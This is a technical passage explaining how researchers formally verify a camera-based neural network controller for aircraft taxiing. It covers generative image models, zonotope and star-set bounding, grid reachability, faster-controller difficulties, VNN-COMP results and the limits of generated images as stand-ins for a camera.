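The generator comes from a conditional generative adversarial network, which is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator *G* takes the aircraft's state *x* and some random numbers *z*, and outputs an image. The discriminator *D* takes an image and a state, and outputs the probability that the image is a real one recorded at that state. In the standard form, training looks for

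$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}[\log D(o, x)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(G(x,z), x))]$$

where *o* is a real image recorded at state *x*. Training changes the discriminator to make this expression larger, which means rating real images high and generated ones low. It changes the generator to make the expression smaller, which requires images that the discriminator rates as real. Because the discriminator also receives the state, a realistic picture of the runway from the wrong position still gets a low rating. After training, only the generator is needed.

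Katz and colleagues trained their image generator on 10,000 images from the X-Plane simulator, reduced to the 8 by 16 grayscale format. According to their released code, the images come from random places within a "clean 200 meter stretch" of the runway. The small network was trained on a broader set of 51,463 images, recorded as the aircraft weaved down the whole runway.

The data set labels each image with the cross-track error, the heading error and the distance along the runway, but the generator receives only the first two labels. Images that share these two labels can still differ. For example, where the centerline dashes appear in the image depends on how far along the runway the aircraft is. The two random numbers *z*, called latent variables, account for such differences, and neither has an assigned meaning.

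Without latent variables, the generator could produce only one image for each state. Training it to match the recorded images pixel by pixel would push that image toward their average, in which the dashes blur into a faint continuous line. A proof based on that image would not cover the gaps between the dashes, where Julian and colleagues found the network easiest to mislead.

The first generator was a deep convolutional network, which builds up a picture through several layers of filters. Proof software has trouble with such networks, so the team distilled this one by training a simpler network to copy it. The copy, a plain network with four hidden layers of 256 units, was trained to output the same image as the large generator for the same inputs. This is easier than adversarial training because every input has one correct answer and the large generator can supply as many examples as needed.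 But the proof applies only to the copy, so it doesn't cover images that only the large generator can produce.

### One network with four inputs

The generator outputs a 128-pixel image, which is what the small network takes as input, so the two can be joined into a single network. This combined network takes four numbers (the true cross-track error, the true heading error and the two latent variables) and outputs estimates of the two errors. The pixels become an intermediate result, so the software never has to consider arbitrary combinations of them.

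Both networks are built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The generator, which stands in for the camera, has 1,024 of them and the small network has 32, so the generator accounts for about 97 percent of the units in the proof. The team therefore needed a compact generator, even though the network they wanted to verify was already tiny.

The steering law adds one more linear step, which turns the two estimates into a command. The resulting verification problem is the kind Julian and Kochenderfer had solved for collision avoidance, except that it includes two latent variables. The proof covers all values of both variables from −0.8 to 0.8, a range the team had narrowed after training.

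### Bounding the steering command

The team considered cross-track errors of up to 11 m and heading errors of up to 30 degrees on either side. They divided each range into 128 equal parts, giving 16,384 rectangular cells, each about 0.17 m wide and 0.47 degrees high. The generator learned from only 10,000 real images, so more than a third of the cells contain none, and it has to interpolate there.

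For each cell, the software must find the lowest and highest steering commands that the joined network can produce, over all positions and headings in the cell and all values of the latent variables. Testing many individual points could miss these extremes, so Katz and colleagues used a branch-and-bound search. *ZoPE* (Strong, Katz and colleagues, 2021) describes a closely related version in detail.

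The search represents a set of possible values as a zonotope, which is a box that may be sheared or have extra pairs of parallel sides. A zonotope has a centre *c* and a list of vectors *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on, called generators (which have nothing to do with the image generator). It contains every point that can be written as

$$c + \sum_j \epsilon_j g_j, \qquad -1 \le \epsilon_j \le 1$$

The software starts with the box of permitted inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a zonotope that contains every value the layer could output. The linear part of a layer turns one zonotope exactly into another. A ReLU also adds no error if its input is always positive or always negative. If the input can have either sign, the output bends at zero. A zonotope cannot represent that bend exactly, so the software encloses it in a slanted band. For an input *x* between −1 and 3, the band runs from 0.75*x* to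 0.75*x* + 0.75. It contains the correct output for every *x*, along with many incorrect ones.

The last zonotope contains all possible pairs of estimates. Finding the extreme commands over it takes only a short formula. If *a* is the vector of the steering law's coefficients, (−0.74, −0.44), the command lies between

$$a \cdot c - \sum_j |a \cdot g_j| \quad \text{and} \quad a \cdot c + \sum_j |a \cdot g_j|$$

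These limits are safe to rely on but may be too wide, because the bands include values that the network can't produce. The search narrows the limits by splitting the box of inputs into smaller boxes. On a smaller box, fewer ReLUs have inputs that change sign, and the bands are thinner.

Suppose the software is searching for the lowest command, and the formula gives a lower limit of −5.0 degrees for the whole box. Running the network on the point at the centre of the box gives −3.9, so the true minimum is between −5.0 and −3.9. The software cuts the box in half and finds that the command is at least −4.6 in one half and at least −3.7 in the other. It can discard the second half, because every command there is higher than the −3.9 already found. It then splits the first half again, and continues until the gap between the proved limit and the lowest command found is at most 0.0001. A sound proof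 uses the proved limit, not the lowest command found, so the remaining gap can only make the result more conservative.

Splitting works because there are only four inputs. Halving the range of each input once gives 16 boxes. Doing the same for 128 separate pixels would give about 3 × 10^38 boxes. For this reason, Strong and colleagues expect their method to scale poorly to networks with many inputs.

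The whole grid requires 32,768 of these searches, a minimum and a maximum for each cell, so speed matters. The released course-project code used mixed-integer programming, which encodes each ReLU as a yes-or-no choice and passes the problem to a general solver. Its instructions recommend an approximate method for larger networks, because the solver might otherwise never finish. Strong and colleagues found that their search was 85 times faster than a mixed-integer baseline on a batch of problems taken from the taxiing study.

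### One cell worked through

The next step is to work out where the aircraft can be one second later. The controller issues one command per second, and the motion equations run in 20 steps of 0.05 s while the wheel stays at that angle. Katz and colleagues used the fact that the sine and tangent both increase over the relevant range. The highest possible heading therefore comes from the highest starting heading and the highest command, and the greatest possible cross-track error comes from the greatest starting error and the highest headings along the way. The lowest values follow in the same way. For the upper limits, with angles in radians, each of the 20 steps is

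$$p_{\max} \leftarrow p_{\max} + 0.25 \sin\theta_{\max}$$

$$\theta_{\max} \leftarrow \theta_{\max} + 0.05 \tan\phi_{\max}$$

Take the cell that extends from 4.98 to 5.16 m off the centerline and from 0 to 0.47 degrees in heading. With perfect estimates, the commands in this cell would lie between −4.02 and −3.69 degrees. Suppose the search finds that the joined network can produce anything from −4.5 to −3.2 degrees. (These two limits are invented for the example. They correspond to estimates that are wrong by up to about 0.65 m.) The equations then give the following limits:

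| | At the start | One second later |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-track error | 4.98 to 5.16 m | 4.80 to 5.06 m |
| Heading error | 0 to 0.47 degrees | −4.51 to −2.73 degrees |

The new rectangle overlaps three columns and five rows of the grid, so the cell has 15 possible successors. The software records a link from the cell to each. Cai and colleagues ran the calculation with the actual networks for a cell at a similar distance on the other side of the line and got 18 successors.

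After repeating this for every cell, the software has a map of links that covers everything the aircraft can do in one second, for any image the generator can produce. It no longer needs either network and can check both properties by following the links, which is quick and requires no new bounds.

### Never leaving the runway

The first property is that the cross-track error never exceeds 10 m. To check it, the software works backward from the cells where the property is already broken. Let Succ(*c*) be the successors of cell *c*, and let *B*₀ contain every cell that extends past 10 m. Then

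$$B_{k+1} = B_k \cup \{c : \mathrm{Succ}(c) \cap B_k \neq \varnothing\}$$

Each round adds the cells that have at least one link into the current set, so *B*₁ contains the cells from which the aircraft might be off the runway within one second, *B*₂ within two seconds, and so on. The process stops when a round adds nothing, which must happen eventually because there are only 16,384 cells.

Every cell left outside the final set is safe. None of its links leads into the set, because an earlier round would have added any cell with such a link. An aircraft that starts in a safe cell is therefore in another safe cell one second later, and the same is true for each second after that. This result covers any length of time, although the software only calculated one second of motion. Simulations cannot cover unlimited time because each one has to end.

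Katz and colleagues proved the property for most of the grid. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak report in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) that their modified version of the method could verify 90 percent of the state space at the same rate of one image per second. An aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway is safe if its heading error is small enough. The cells without a proof are mainly those where the aircraft starts near an edge and points outward.

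Some of those starts do lead off the runway, however accurate the network is. Suppose the aircraft starts 9.5 m from the centerline, pointing 15 degrees outward. With perfect estimates, the steering law commands −13.6 degrees, but the aircraft is still 10.2 m out after one second because it needs time to turn. To stay on the runway, it has to start within about 9.6 m of the centerline if it points 10 degrees outward, and within just under 8 m if it points 30 degrees outward. By this calculation, a system with perfect perception would leave the runway from about 4 percent of the grid's combinations of heading and position on the runway.

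### Why inconclusive does not mean unsafe

Other cells lack a proof only because the method allows for motion that cannot happen, which is why Katz labels all the unproved cells "potentially unsafe" in her defence slides. A link between two cells means that the software could not rule out the aircraft moving from the first to the second. A chain of links can lead off the runway even if no aircraft could follow the whole chain. For example, an aircraft going from cell A to cell B might always arrive in one corner of B, while only an aircraft in the opposite corner could go on to cell C.

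The worked example contains a small case of this. Every aircraft in the cell moves at least 9 cm toward the centerline in the first second, so none can then be more than 5.06 m from it. But the outermost successor cells extend to 5.16 m, as the starting cell did, and the next step has to allow for an aircraft at their outer edge. The calculated worst case is therefore no closer to the centerline than before. The calculation still succeeds because the aircraft's heading has turned inward, which produces a larger movement toward the centerline in the next second. Near the edge of the runway, there may be no room for such an error.

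An experiment by Cai and colleagues shows that a proof can fail because the analysis is too imprecise, even when the system is safe. They doubled the width and height of the grid cells and started the aircraft within 9 m of the centerline and 10 degrees of straight ahead. The baseline method could no longer prove that the aircraft stayed on the runway, and the first possible violation appeared after three seconds. The aircraft, the controller and the image generator had not changed, and a tighter method proved safety on the same coarse grid.

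A cell marked safe is therefore safe for the system under analysis, but an unmarked cell could be safe or unsafe. One way to check an unmarked cell is to simulate the aircraft from there, with the generator supplying the images. If the aircraft leaves the runway, the cell is unsafe. If it doesn't, someone has to repeat the analysis with smaller cells or a tighter calculation.

### Settling near the centerline

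Staying within 10 m is a weak requirement. An aircraft that wandered from one edge to the other for as long as it taxied would meet it. The second property is that the controller brings the aircraft toward the centerline and keeps it there. To check this, the software follows the links forward. If *R*₀ contains the cells where the aircraft may start, then

$$R_{k+1} = \bigcup_{c \in R_k} \mathrm{Succ}(c)$$

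contains every cell where it may be after *k* + 1 seconds, and perhaps some that it cannot reach. If *R*ₖ₊₁ turns out to be the same as *R*ₖ, the set will never change again, because the same cells always have the same successors. The aircraft must then remain in that set. Nothing guarantees that this will happen. The sets could also alternate between two shapes forever, which is why Cai and colleagues put a time limit on their version of the calculation.

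In the 2021 paper, the aircraft started within 8 m of the centerline and 2 degrees of straight ahead, and the reachable set settled near the center in 16 seconds. In a figure from the journal version, which ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues reproduce, the aircraft starts from a wider range, up to 10 m and 10 degrees, and the reachable set settles in 20 seconds. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues also got 20 seconds with their modified version. When Cai and colleagues reran the baseline from the wider range, the reachable set took 22 seconds to settle.

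In that rerun, the settled set contained 661 cells, about 4 percent of the grid. A block 4.5 m wide and 12 degrees high would have the same area, though the set need not have that shape. The aircraft may keep moving inside the set, because the generator can vary the images and the estimates vary with them. The real range of movement is probably much smaller, since the set includes the same kind of excess as the inconclusive cells.

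The two properties are independent. The wider set of starts includes an aircraft 10 m from the centerline and pointing 10 degrees outward. Even with perfect estimates, it would be off the runway after one second, almost 10.4 m from the centerline, before the controller brought it back. This start meets the second property but not the first. An engineer who wanted both would have to start the aircraft from cells that pass the backward check.

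### The exact guarantee

Written out in full, the first result is a statement about the joined system. Let *S* be the set of states in the cells proved safe, *D* the motion over one second, *C* the small network with its steering law, and *G* the distilled generator. For every starting state *x*₀ in *S*, every sequence of latent variables *z*₀, *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on in the permitted range, and every number of seconds *k*,

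$$x_{k+1} = D(x_k,\, C(G(x_k, z_k))) \;\Rightarrow\; |p_k| \le 10$$

where *p*ₖ is the cross-track error in state *x*ₖ, in metres. The latent variables may take new values every second, with no limit on how far they jump. This follows from how the software finds the successors. It considers the full range of latent variables for every cell and ignores what they were a second earlier.

The guarantee therefore covers some of the most difficult patterns of error, including a lasting bias, in which the latent variables stay at their most harmful values, and an alternating pattern like the one that adaptive stress testing found. It covers these errors only if they come from images that the generator can produce. The guarantee uses no probabilities, so it doesn't depend on assumptions about which sequences are likely, as the log-likelihoods in the adaptive stress testing study do.

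Allowing every sequence makes the proof harder than necessary, because it has to rule out failures even when the dashes jump about at random. On a real runway, the view changes gradually as the aircraft rolls forward, and the dashes move through the picture in a regular order. Some cells may be inconclusive only because of sequences that no runway could produce.

However, the proof covers only a very small share of the images a camera could record. For a given aircraft state, the generated images vary with only two latent variables, so they form a two-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space. Changing a single pixel usually gives an image off that surface, which the proof doesn't cover. The disturbances that Julian and colleagues computed with Marabou are almost certainly outside the guarantee, so the failures they cause don't contradict it.

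Strong and colleagues suggest a way to cover images close to those the generator produces. Their optimizer can add a buffer of small pixel changes between the generator and the controller, then find the worst command over every image within the buffer. This would combine the generator with the local robustness checks used on single images. However, it brings back the problem of many dimensions, because the search has to solve a second optimization problem over the controller at each step of the first. Strong and colleagues expect the running time to grow quickly as the buffer gets larger or the controller more complex.

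The guarantee also has no time limit, but the generator's training images cover only 200 m of runway, which the aircraft crosses in 40 seconds at 5 m/s. The aircraft needs 16 to 22 seconds to settle near the centre, and in that time it travels at most 110 m, which is within the stretch covered. The claim that it never leaves the runway in effect assumes that the same clean 200 m repeats indefinitely. That imaginary runway has no crossing that hides the centerline, like the one where the aircraft strayed in the simulations of Fremont and colleagues.

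## Tighter proofs and faster control

The proof by Katz and colleagues allowed for many movements that no aircraft could make. Cai and colleagues traced these impossible movements to two sources and found a remedy for each. Their proofs are much tighter but take far longer to compute. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues, also at Stony Brook University, studied the problem that these methods can prove less about a controller when it acts more often.

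### Where the excess comes from

One source of error, which Cai and colleagues call one-step error, arises within a single second of motion. The original method, their baseline, bounds the commands separately and ignores which command goes with which state.

Take again the cell from 4.98 to 5.16 m off the centerline and from 0 to 0.47 degrees in heading, this time with perfect estimates. In one second the aircraft travels 5 m, which is also the distance between its front and main wheels, so for small angles its heading changes by almost exactly the steering angle. The new heading is therefore about

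$$\theta_{\text{new}} \approx \theta + \phi = 0.56\,\theta - 0.74\,p$$

Across the cell, the sum of the heading and the steering command runs from −3.8 to −3.4 degrees. The baseline first finds that the command lies between −4.02 and −3.69 degrees. It then adds the lowest command to the lowest heading and the highest command to the highest heading, which gives −4.0 to −3.2 degrees, a range twice as wide. An aircraft could reach the upper limit only if it pointed as far outward as the cell allows and got the weakest correction, which can't happen because the steering law steers harder the further outward the aircraft points.

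The other source of error is the rounding up to whole cells after each second. Cai and colleagues call this multi-step error because it builds up with every step. It also makes the one-step error worse, because a rectangle that is too wide touches more cells, and each extra cell produces another rectangle that is too wide.

### Putting the motion inside the network

To address one-step error, the software composes the image generator, the small network, the steering law and the motion into one function. It then bounds the aircraft's next state directly instead of bounding the command first, which preserves the link between state and command.

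Cai and colleagues first tried to add the motion equations to the network as a final layer and pass the result to α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN), a leading neural network verifier. It calculates upper and lower limits for each layer in turn, beginning with rough limits that it later refines. The motion equations include the tangent of the steering angle, and the tangent grows without limit as the angle approaches 90 degrees. The aircraft never steers nearly that far, but in the first round of refinement the rough limits on the angle extended past 90 degrees, so the new heading had no finite limits and the calculation failed.

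They succeeded with nnenum, a verifier that Bak had written earlier. It represents sets of values as star sets. A star set resembles the zonotope of the original proof, with extra linear conditions on the coefficients:

$$c + \sum_j \epsilon_j g_j, \qquad -1 \le \epsilon_j \le 1, \qquad H\epsilon \le h$$

The conditions *Hε* ≤ *h* let nnenum treat ReLUs exactly. If a ReLU's input can have either sign, the program splits the set into a piece with positive inputs and a piece with negative inputs, and records the split as a new condition. The ReLU is linear on each piece, so nnenum doesn't need to enclose it in a slanted band. The same coefficients describe the starting state and the resulting command, so the set records which states produce each command.

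The sine and tangent in the motion still need an approximation. Around a central point *z*\*, the method replaces the motion *f* with a straight-line approximation and adds a range *L* that is sure to contain the error:

$$x_{\text{new}} \in f(z^*) + A\,(z - z^*) + L$$

Here *z* combines the state and the command, and *A* contains the slopes of *f* at *z*\*. The added range is tiny in practice. For a command near −4 degrees that can vary by half a degree either way, it widens the heading range by about 0.0003 degrees over one second, while a cell is 0.47 degrees high. Because nnenum has already computed the possible commands exactly, the method never evaluates the tangent over a range that includes 90 degrees.

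The exact method can double the number of pieces at each undecided ReLU, and it works only on networks built entirely from ReLUs. The small network and its distilled generator meet this condition, but many modern image networks do not.

### Two seconds in one calculation

Composition does not change the rounding between steps. To reduce it, Cai and colleagues unrolled the loop by joining two copies of the composed system end to end and calculating two seconds of motion at once. The joined system has six inputs: the two starting errors and two latent variables for each of the two images. The state after the first second stays in star-set form and feeds directly into the second copy, so the software rounds half as often. The software must also run the one-second calculation to cover the odd-numbered seconds, because an aircraft could leave the runway and return between two even-numbered ones.

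The table compares the methods on the original grid. For the settled set, the aircraft starts within 10 m of the centerline and heads within 10 degrees of straight ahead.

| Method | Cells reachable from one cell after two seconds | Cells in the settled set | Time to settle | Machine time for all cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55 | 661 | 22 s | Not reported |
| Composition | 40 | 383 | 22 s | 51 hours |
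| Composition and two-step unrolling | 25 | 240 | 26 s | 3,955 hours |

After only one second, composition had already cut the number of cells reachable from the single starting cell from 18 to 13.

The baseline's settled set is 175 percent larger than the two-step one. All three sets contain every state that the aircraft can reach in the long run, so at least 421 of the baseline's 661 cells are included only because its method overestimates. If the settled sets were rectangular blocks of the same proportions, the two-step method would shrink the block from 4.5 m by 12 degrees to 2.7 m by about 7 degrees. Some excess remains, since the simulated runs stay inside an even smaller area.

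The baseline took 22 seconds to settle in this rerun, compared with 16 in the 2021 paper by Katz and colleagues. Most of the gap probably comes from the narrower range of starting states in 2021, since the journal version took 20 seconds from the wider range. Cai and colleagues do not explain the remaining two-second difference. In their rerun, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues got slightly different sets from the original ones, and they attribute this to differences in how the programs handle the motion and bound the network's output. Such details could easily shift the settling time, because the set counts as settled only when every cell has stopped changing, so one borderline cell can delay it.

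On the original grid, the tighter methods confirm what the baseline could already prove. They matter more when there is less room for error. On the coarser grid, where the baseline failed, composition alone failed too, and only two-step unrolling could prove that the aircraft stayed on the runway. Cai and colleagues also tried a controller with a less-trained network, which brought the aircraft back more slowly. For an aircraft starting up to 9.9 m to one side and pointing up to 10 degrees inward, the baseline showed that it might leave the runway after 15 seconds, but both new methods proved that it would not. A controller that steers the aircraft firmly toward the center offsets some of the excess by shrinking the reachable set every second, while under a weak controller the excess accumulates.

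The two-step calculation took about 77 times as long as the one-step version, at more than 14 minutes per cell instead of 11 seconds. It would have taken over five months on a single machine, but the team spread the work over several. They did not attempt three steps for the aircraft. The size of the grid also limits the method. Adding a third state variable with 128 divisions, such as a speed that can change, would multiply the number of cells by 128 and bring even the one-step calculation to about 6,500 hours.

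### Why a faster controller is harder to verify

The controller in all these proofs acts once a second, which is slow. A controller that acts more often responds to newer images and normally steers better. But the proofs round at every control step, so a faster controller means more rounding over the same distance.

An aircraft pointing 5 degrees toward the centerline moves 44 cm sideways in one second, or about two and a half cells. If the controller acts 100 times a second, the aircraft moves only 4 mm between commands. An aircraft at the outer edge of a cell is still in that cell one step later. The next step has to allow for an aircraft at the outer edge again, so the calculation never shows progress toward the center.

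Outward movement has the opposite problem. If the aircraft drifts outward by less than a millimetre, it may enter the next cell, and the software then allows for it being anywhere in that cell, up to 17 cm further out. This can happen 100 times a second, so in the calculation the aircraft can slide sideways at 17 m/s, more than three times its forward speed. It can get from the centerline to the edge of the runway in about 0.6 seconds, so no state can be proved safe.

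Cai and colleagues found the same effect in a second test system, a car that has to stop behind a stationary vehicle. A neural network decides from camera images how hard the car brakes. At 20 commands a second, the one-step method could not prove any starting state safe, even with the car 60 m away and barely moving. With two steps unrolled, the method proved 384 of the 10,000 cells safe, and with three it proved 2,669, but 38.7 percent of cells remained inconclusive.

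They then slowed the controller down. In simulation the car did slightly worse, with 1.7 percent more unsafe starting cells at 10 commands a second and 4.4 percent more at five. But the share of inconclusive cells after three-step unrolling fell to 7.4 percent at 10 commands a second and 3.5 percent at five. Choosing the control rate by how much can be proved would therefore favor a slower controller, even though the car brakes worse with it. (A table in the paper's appendix swaps the labels for five and 20 commands a second.)

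The braking study also tested these methods beyond small networks. One version of the controller used a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, and read colour images with 24 times as many values as the small network's input. Cai and colleagues could not analyse this version exactly, but they could use α,β-CROWN because the car's motion is linear and contains no tangent. After three-step unrolling, only 7.8 percent of cells remained inconclusive, but the analysis took about 3,600 hours of machine time.

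The proof covers very little variation in the images. It restricts each of the generator's four latent variables to within 0.01 of zero, while in training they followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. About four in a billion random draws would put all four variables in that range. The team acknowledges that wider ranges, larger images and generators that produce video would all need methods that scale better.

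### Steering continuously

Unrolling a fixed number of steps helps less as the controller gets faster, because the steps cover less time. At 100 commands a second, two steps cover only a fiftieth of a second. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues assumed instead that the controller updates its command continuously. The length of a step in the analysis then no longer depends on the controller, so the software can let the aircraft move a useful distance before rounding.

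The difficulty is that the command now changes throughout the step. Programs that calculate reachable sets for continuous motion expect a system of differential equations, and they cannot handle one that contains more than a thousand ReLUs. The team therefore replaced the network, cell by cell, with a simple linear formula and an error term:

$$\phi = a_1 p + a_2 \theta + b + u, \qquad u_{\min} \le u \le u_{\max}$$

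The coefficients *a*₁, *a*₂ and *b* differ from cell to cell. The term *u* stands for everything the formula misses, including the effect of the latent variables, and may change at any moment within its limits.

Each formula has to hold wherever the aircraft might go during the step, but calculating this reachable set requires the formula. The team therefore simulated the aircraft from random points in the cell, drew a region around the start and end points, and enlarged it by a margin. They fitted the formula to the network's commands in that region and took the largest differences in each direction as the limits on *u*. A program called CORA then calculated the reachable set. If any of it fell outside the region, even in the middle of the step, they increased the margin and started again.

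The table shows how much of the state space the researchers could verify as never leading off the runway. For the fixed rates, they adapted their own program to imitate the baseline.

| Commands per second | Share of cells verified |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |
| Continuous, with error limits widened by 10% | 83% |

The continuous method did better than the fixed-rate analysis at 10 commands a second and far better than at 100. It also showed the aircraft settling in a small area near the centerline, whereas the fixed-rate sets grew as the rate increased. Its share is still lower than the fixed-rate share at one command a second. Since continuous steering should be at least as good in practice, the shortfall presumably comes from the linear formulas and their error terms.

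A proof about continuous steering does not automatically apply to a real controller, which holds each command until the next image arrives. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues note that real systems run neither continuously nor at a perfectly fixed rate, and they leave varying rates to later work. For a fast controller, the difference between held and continuous steering may be small enough to include in the error term, but that would need its own proof.

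### The checks that did not finish

The limits on *u* are the weakest part of the argument. If the network can produce a command outside them, the reachable set may be too small, and a cell marked safe may not be. For every cell, a verifier therefore has to confirm that

$$a_1 p + a_2\theta + b + u_{\min} \;\le\; f(p,\theta,z) \;\le\; a_1 p + a_2\theta + b + u_{\max}$$

for all positions and headings in the region and all permitted latent variables *z*, where *f* is the command from the joined generator and network.

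ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues ran these checks with α,β-CROWN and nnenum. For about 80 percent of the cells, neither tool could confirm or refute the limits. Most α,β-CROWN runs had not finished after 12 hours, and nnenum mostly stopped with an error. The checks that finished usually confirmed the limits, but in a few cells the tools found commands about 5 percent outside them. The team therefore widened all the limits by 10 percent and got the 83 percent in the last row of the table.

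That figure is therefore conditional on the unfinished checks. The safety of one cell depends on the formulas for every other cell the aircraft may pass through on its way to the center. Four fifths of the checks are unfinished, so few if any starting states have a complete proof. The fixed-rate figures used the same error limits, so the comparison between rates is fair, but every row in it depends on unfinished checks.

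The team suspected that the tools failed because the permitted output range depends on the input, whereas verifiers usually check whether a network's output stays within fixed bounds. To use α,β-CROWN, they had to add a connection that carried the input values through to the output.

They submitted a set of these checks as a benchmark, LinearizeNN, to VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural network verifiers. It was in use by 2024, when *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) listed nnenum and Marabou among the tools entered for it. The benchmark has 60 checks. In 2025, six of seven tools solved all of them and the seventh, NNV, solved 41, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). *The 7th International Verification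 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 tools. Nine of them, including NNV, solved all 60 checks, and the others solved 54, 15 and none.

Both α,β-CROWN and nnenum had perfect scores in both years, although the time limit in 2026 averaged only 15 minutes per check. Better software may explain part of the change. In 2024, the α,β-CROWN team reported improvements to the way the tool splits a network's inputs, which should suit a network with only four inputs. The 60 checks may also be easier than the ones that timed out, as the benchmark's description does not explain how they were chosen. They are not trivial, though, since SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that does no splitting, solved only 15 of them in 2026.

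SobolBox's perfect score also means less than the others because its answers are not proofs. The tool tests many sample inputs and reports that a property holds if none of them comes close to breaking it. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The other eight perfect scores in 2026 came from tools designed to give proofs, and those tools all agree with SobolBox that 59 of the checks hold and one fails.

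The failed check means that in at least one region the network can steer outside the limits the taxiing proof assumed, so someone would have to widen the limits there and repeat the analysis. The 60 checks cover only a small sample of the grid's 16,384 cells. If the rest are no harder, checking them all at 15 minutes each would take about 4,100 hours of machine time, roughly what Cai and colleagues used for two-step unrolling, so a complete continuous-time proof now looks feasible.

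Any such proof would still rely on the verifier being free of bugs. In the 2026 main track, the organizers counted 58 answers from nnenum as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, though none were on LinearizeNN. Some of these may be false alarms, which would not make an unsafe system look safe. Ladner and colleagues propose, as a longer-term goal, requiring tools to produce a proof whenever they report that a property holds, so that a separate program could check the answer.

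## How well generated images stand in for the camera

Tighter calculations and better verifiers bring a proof closer to what the aircraft can do when it steers by generated images, but they don't make those images any more like a real camera's.

Researchers can measure part of the gap between generated and camera images by checking whether the generator reproduces the variety in its training images. Conditions missing from the training images are a bigger problem, because no test on those images can show what would happen in those conditions.

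### What the training images leave out

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz and colleagues trained the generator only on 8-by-16-pixel grayscale images of a clean 200 m stretch of one simulated runway. They left image noise, other weather and other times of day to future work, so there is no reason to expect the proof to cover the conditions that caused the most trouble in the simulator searches, such as the wing's afternoon shadow or the crossing that hides the centerline. The proof also leaves out skid marks, puddles, other airports and all photographs of real runways.

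The small network's preprocessing gives every image the same mean brightness, which cancels uniform darkening but not a shadow that darkens only part of the picture. Suppose a shadow lowers a quarter of the 128 pixels by 0.2. The mean falls by 0.05, and the preprocessing adds 0.05 to every pixel to restore it. This leaves the shaded pixels 0.15 darker than they would be without the shadow, and the others 0.05 brighter. Every pixel has then changed by more than the 0.028 that Julian and colleagues needed to drive the aircraft off the taxiway. Their changes were computed to do harm, unlike a shadow's, but the example shows how far an ordinary shadow can take an image from those in the training set.

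### Measuring what the generator misses

To check the generator against its own training data, Katz and colleagues used a recall metric, which is the distance from a training image to the nearest image that the generator can make. For a recorded image *o*, it is

$$r(o) = \min_{x,\,z} \|G(x,z) - o\|$$

where the minimum covers all the states *x* and latent variables *z* that the search allows. If the distance is small for every training image, the generator reproduces the variety in the data. A proof needs the strict version, in which *x* stays fixed at the state where the camera recorded *o*. A perfect match from a metre further left would not help, because the proof would pair that image with the wrong position.

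Recall matters more to a safety proof than realism does. If the generator can't make some realistic images, the proof is easier but doesn't cover those images. The proof also has to cover any unrealistic images the generator makes, which makes it harder but doesn't weaken the result.

A few matching pairs of pictures, like the two that Cai and colleagues print, can't establish the generator's recall, since recall concerns the real images without a good match. An ordinary search for the nearest generated image may also stop at a mediocre match and make the generator look worse than it is. The optimizer that Strong and colleagues built for steering commands can find the smallest distance to within a small tolerance. They used it to find the nearest generated images to several real runway images. The pairs look alike, with slight differences, which they call "some evidence" that the generator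 captures the images it should.

Before settling on distillation, Katz and colleagues tried training a small, plain generator directly against a discriminator. The recall metric showed that it suffered from mode collapse, a common failure in which a generator learns a few kinds of image that fool the discriminator and never produces the rest. Someone inspecting the images one at a time could miss the problem, because each may look convincing. But training images of the missing kinds have no close match among the generated ones, so their recall distances are large. Mode collapse is particularly dangerous in a proof because less varied images lead to a narrower range of steering commands, which makes the system look safer. The distilled generator avoids training against a discriminator by copying the outputs of a larger network that has already learned the variety.

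In training, both latent variables ran from −1 to 1, but near the ends of that range the generator produced images with visible artifacts, which would have made the proof needlessly harder. The team therefore also limited both variables to values from −0.8 to 0.8 for the proof, which keeps 64 percent of the square they span. This could remove realistic images too, if any need latent values near the ends, so the recall distances have to stay small over the narrower range as well.

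These distances are limited evidence because they apply only to recorded images, and more than a third of the proof's grid cells contain none. Strong and colleagues point out that the distances also depend on how they are measured. Under the usual Euclidean distance, a difference of 0.5 in one pixel counts the same as a difference of 0.044 in each of the 128 pixels. The first might be a paint spot and the second a slight haze, and they may not affect the network's output equally.

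### From similar pictures to similar commands

Even a very small recall distance does not extend the proof to real images by itself, because a network can respond strongly to a small change. Suppose the camera records an image *o* at state *x*, and the nearest image that the generator can make at that state is no more than *d* away. Let *C* be the network with its steering law. Suppose also that somebody has proved that, over such distances, the command changes by at most *K* per unit of distance. Then

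$$|C(o) - C(G(x,z))| \le K\,\|o - G(x,z)\| \le K d$$

The proof already has limits on the command for every generated image in a grid cell, *φ*min and *φ*max. For the real image, the command must therefore lie between

$$\phi_{\min} - K d \quad \text{and} \quad \phi_{\max} + K d$$

The software could widen the limits by this amount in every cell, recompute the successors and repeat the safety check. If the check still succeeded, the result would cover real images as well as generated ones. This would require a *d* that holds for every image the camera might record and a *K* that holds around every generated image. Nobody has proved either bound for TaxiNet. Verifiers can bound the network's response around one image at a time. The noise buffer that Strong and colleagues proposed would bound it around all the generated images, but they report no taxiing result for it.

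The stress tests by Julian and colleagues suggest that *K* is large. With the original controller, changes of up to 0.04 per pixel that always pushed the command in the same direction took the aircraft from near the centerline to 10 m off it. Because the controller keeps steering back toward the line, the changes must have shifted the network's estimates by the equivalent of very roughly 10 m. If the effect is proportional to the size of the change, a difference of 0.01 in every pixel could shift the estimates by the equivalent of 2.5 m, or nearly 2 degrees of steering under the later law. With perfect estimates, the commands within one grid cell differ by only about a third of a degree.

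This worst case is probably too pessimistic, because nobody designs a generator's errors to mislead the network, and random changes did much less harm in the same study. But a generator's errors aren't random either. If a generator always draws the dashes slightly too faint, for example, that error could push the aircraft the same way each time.

### World models with physical inputs

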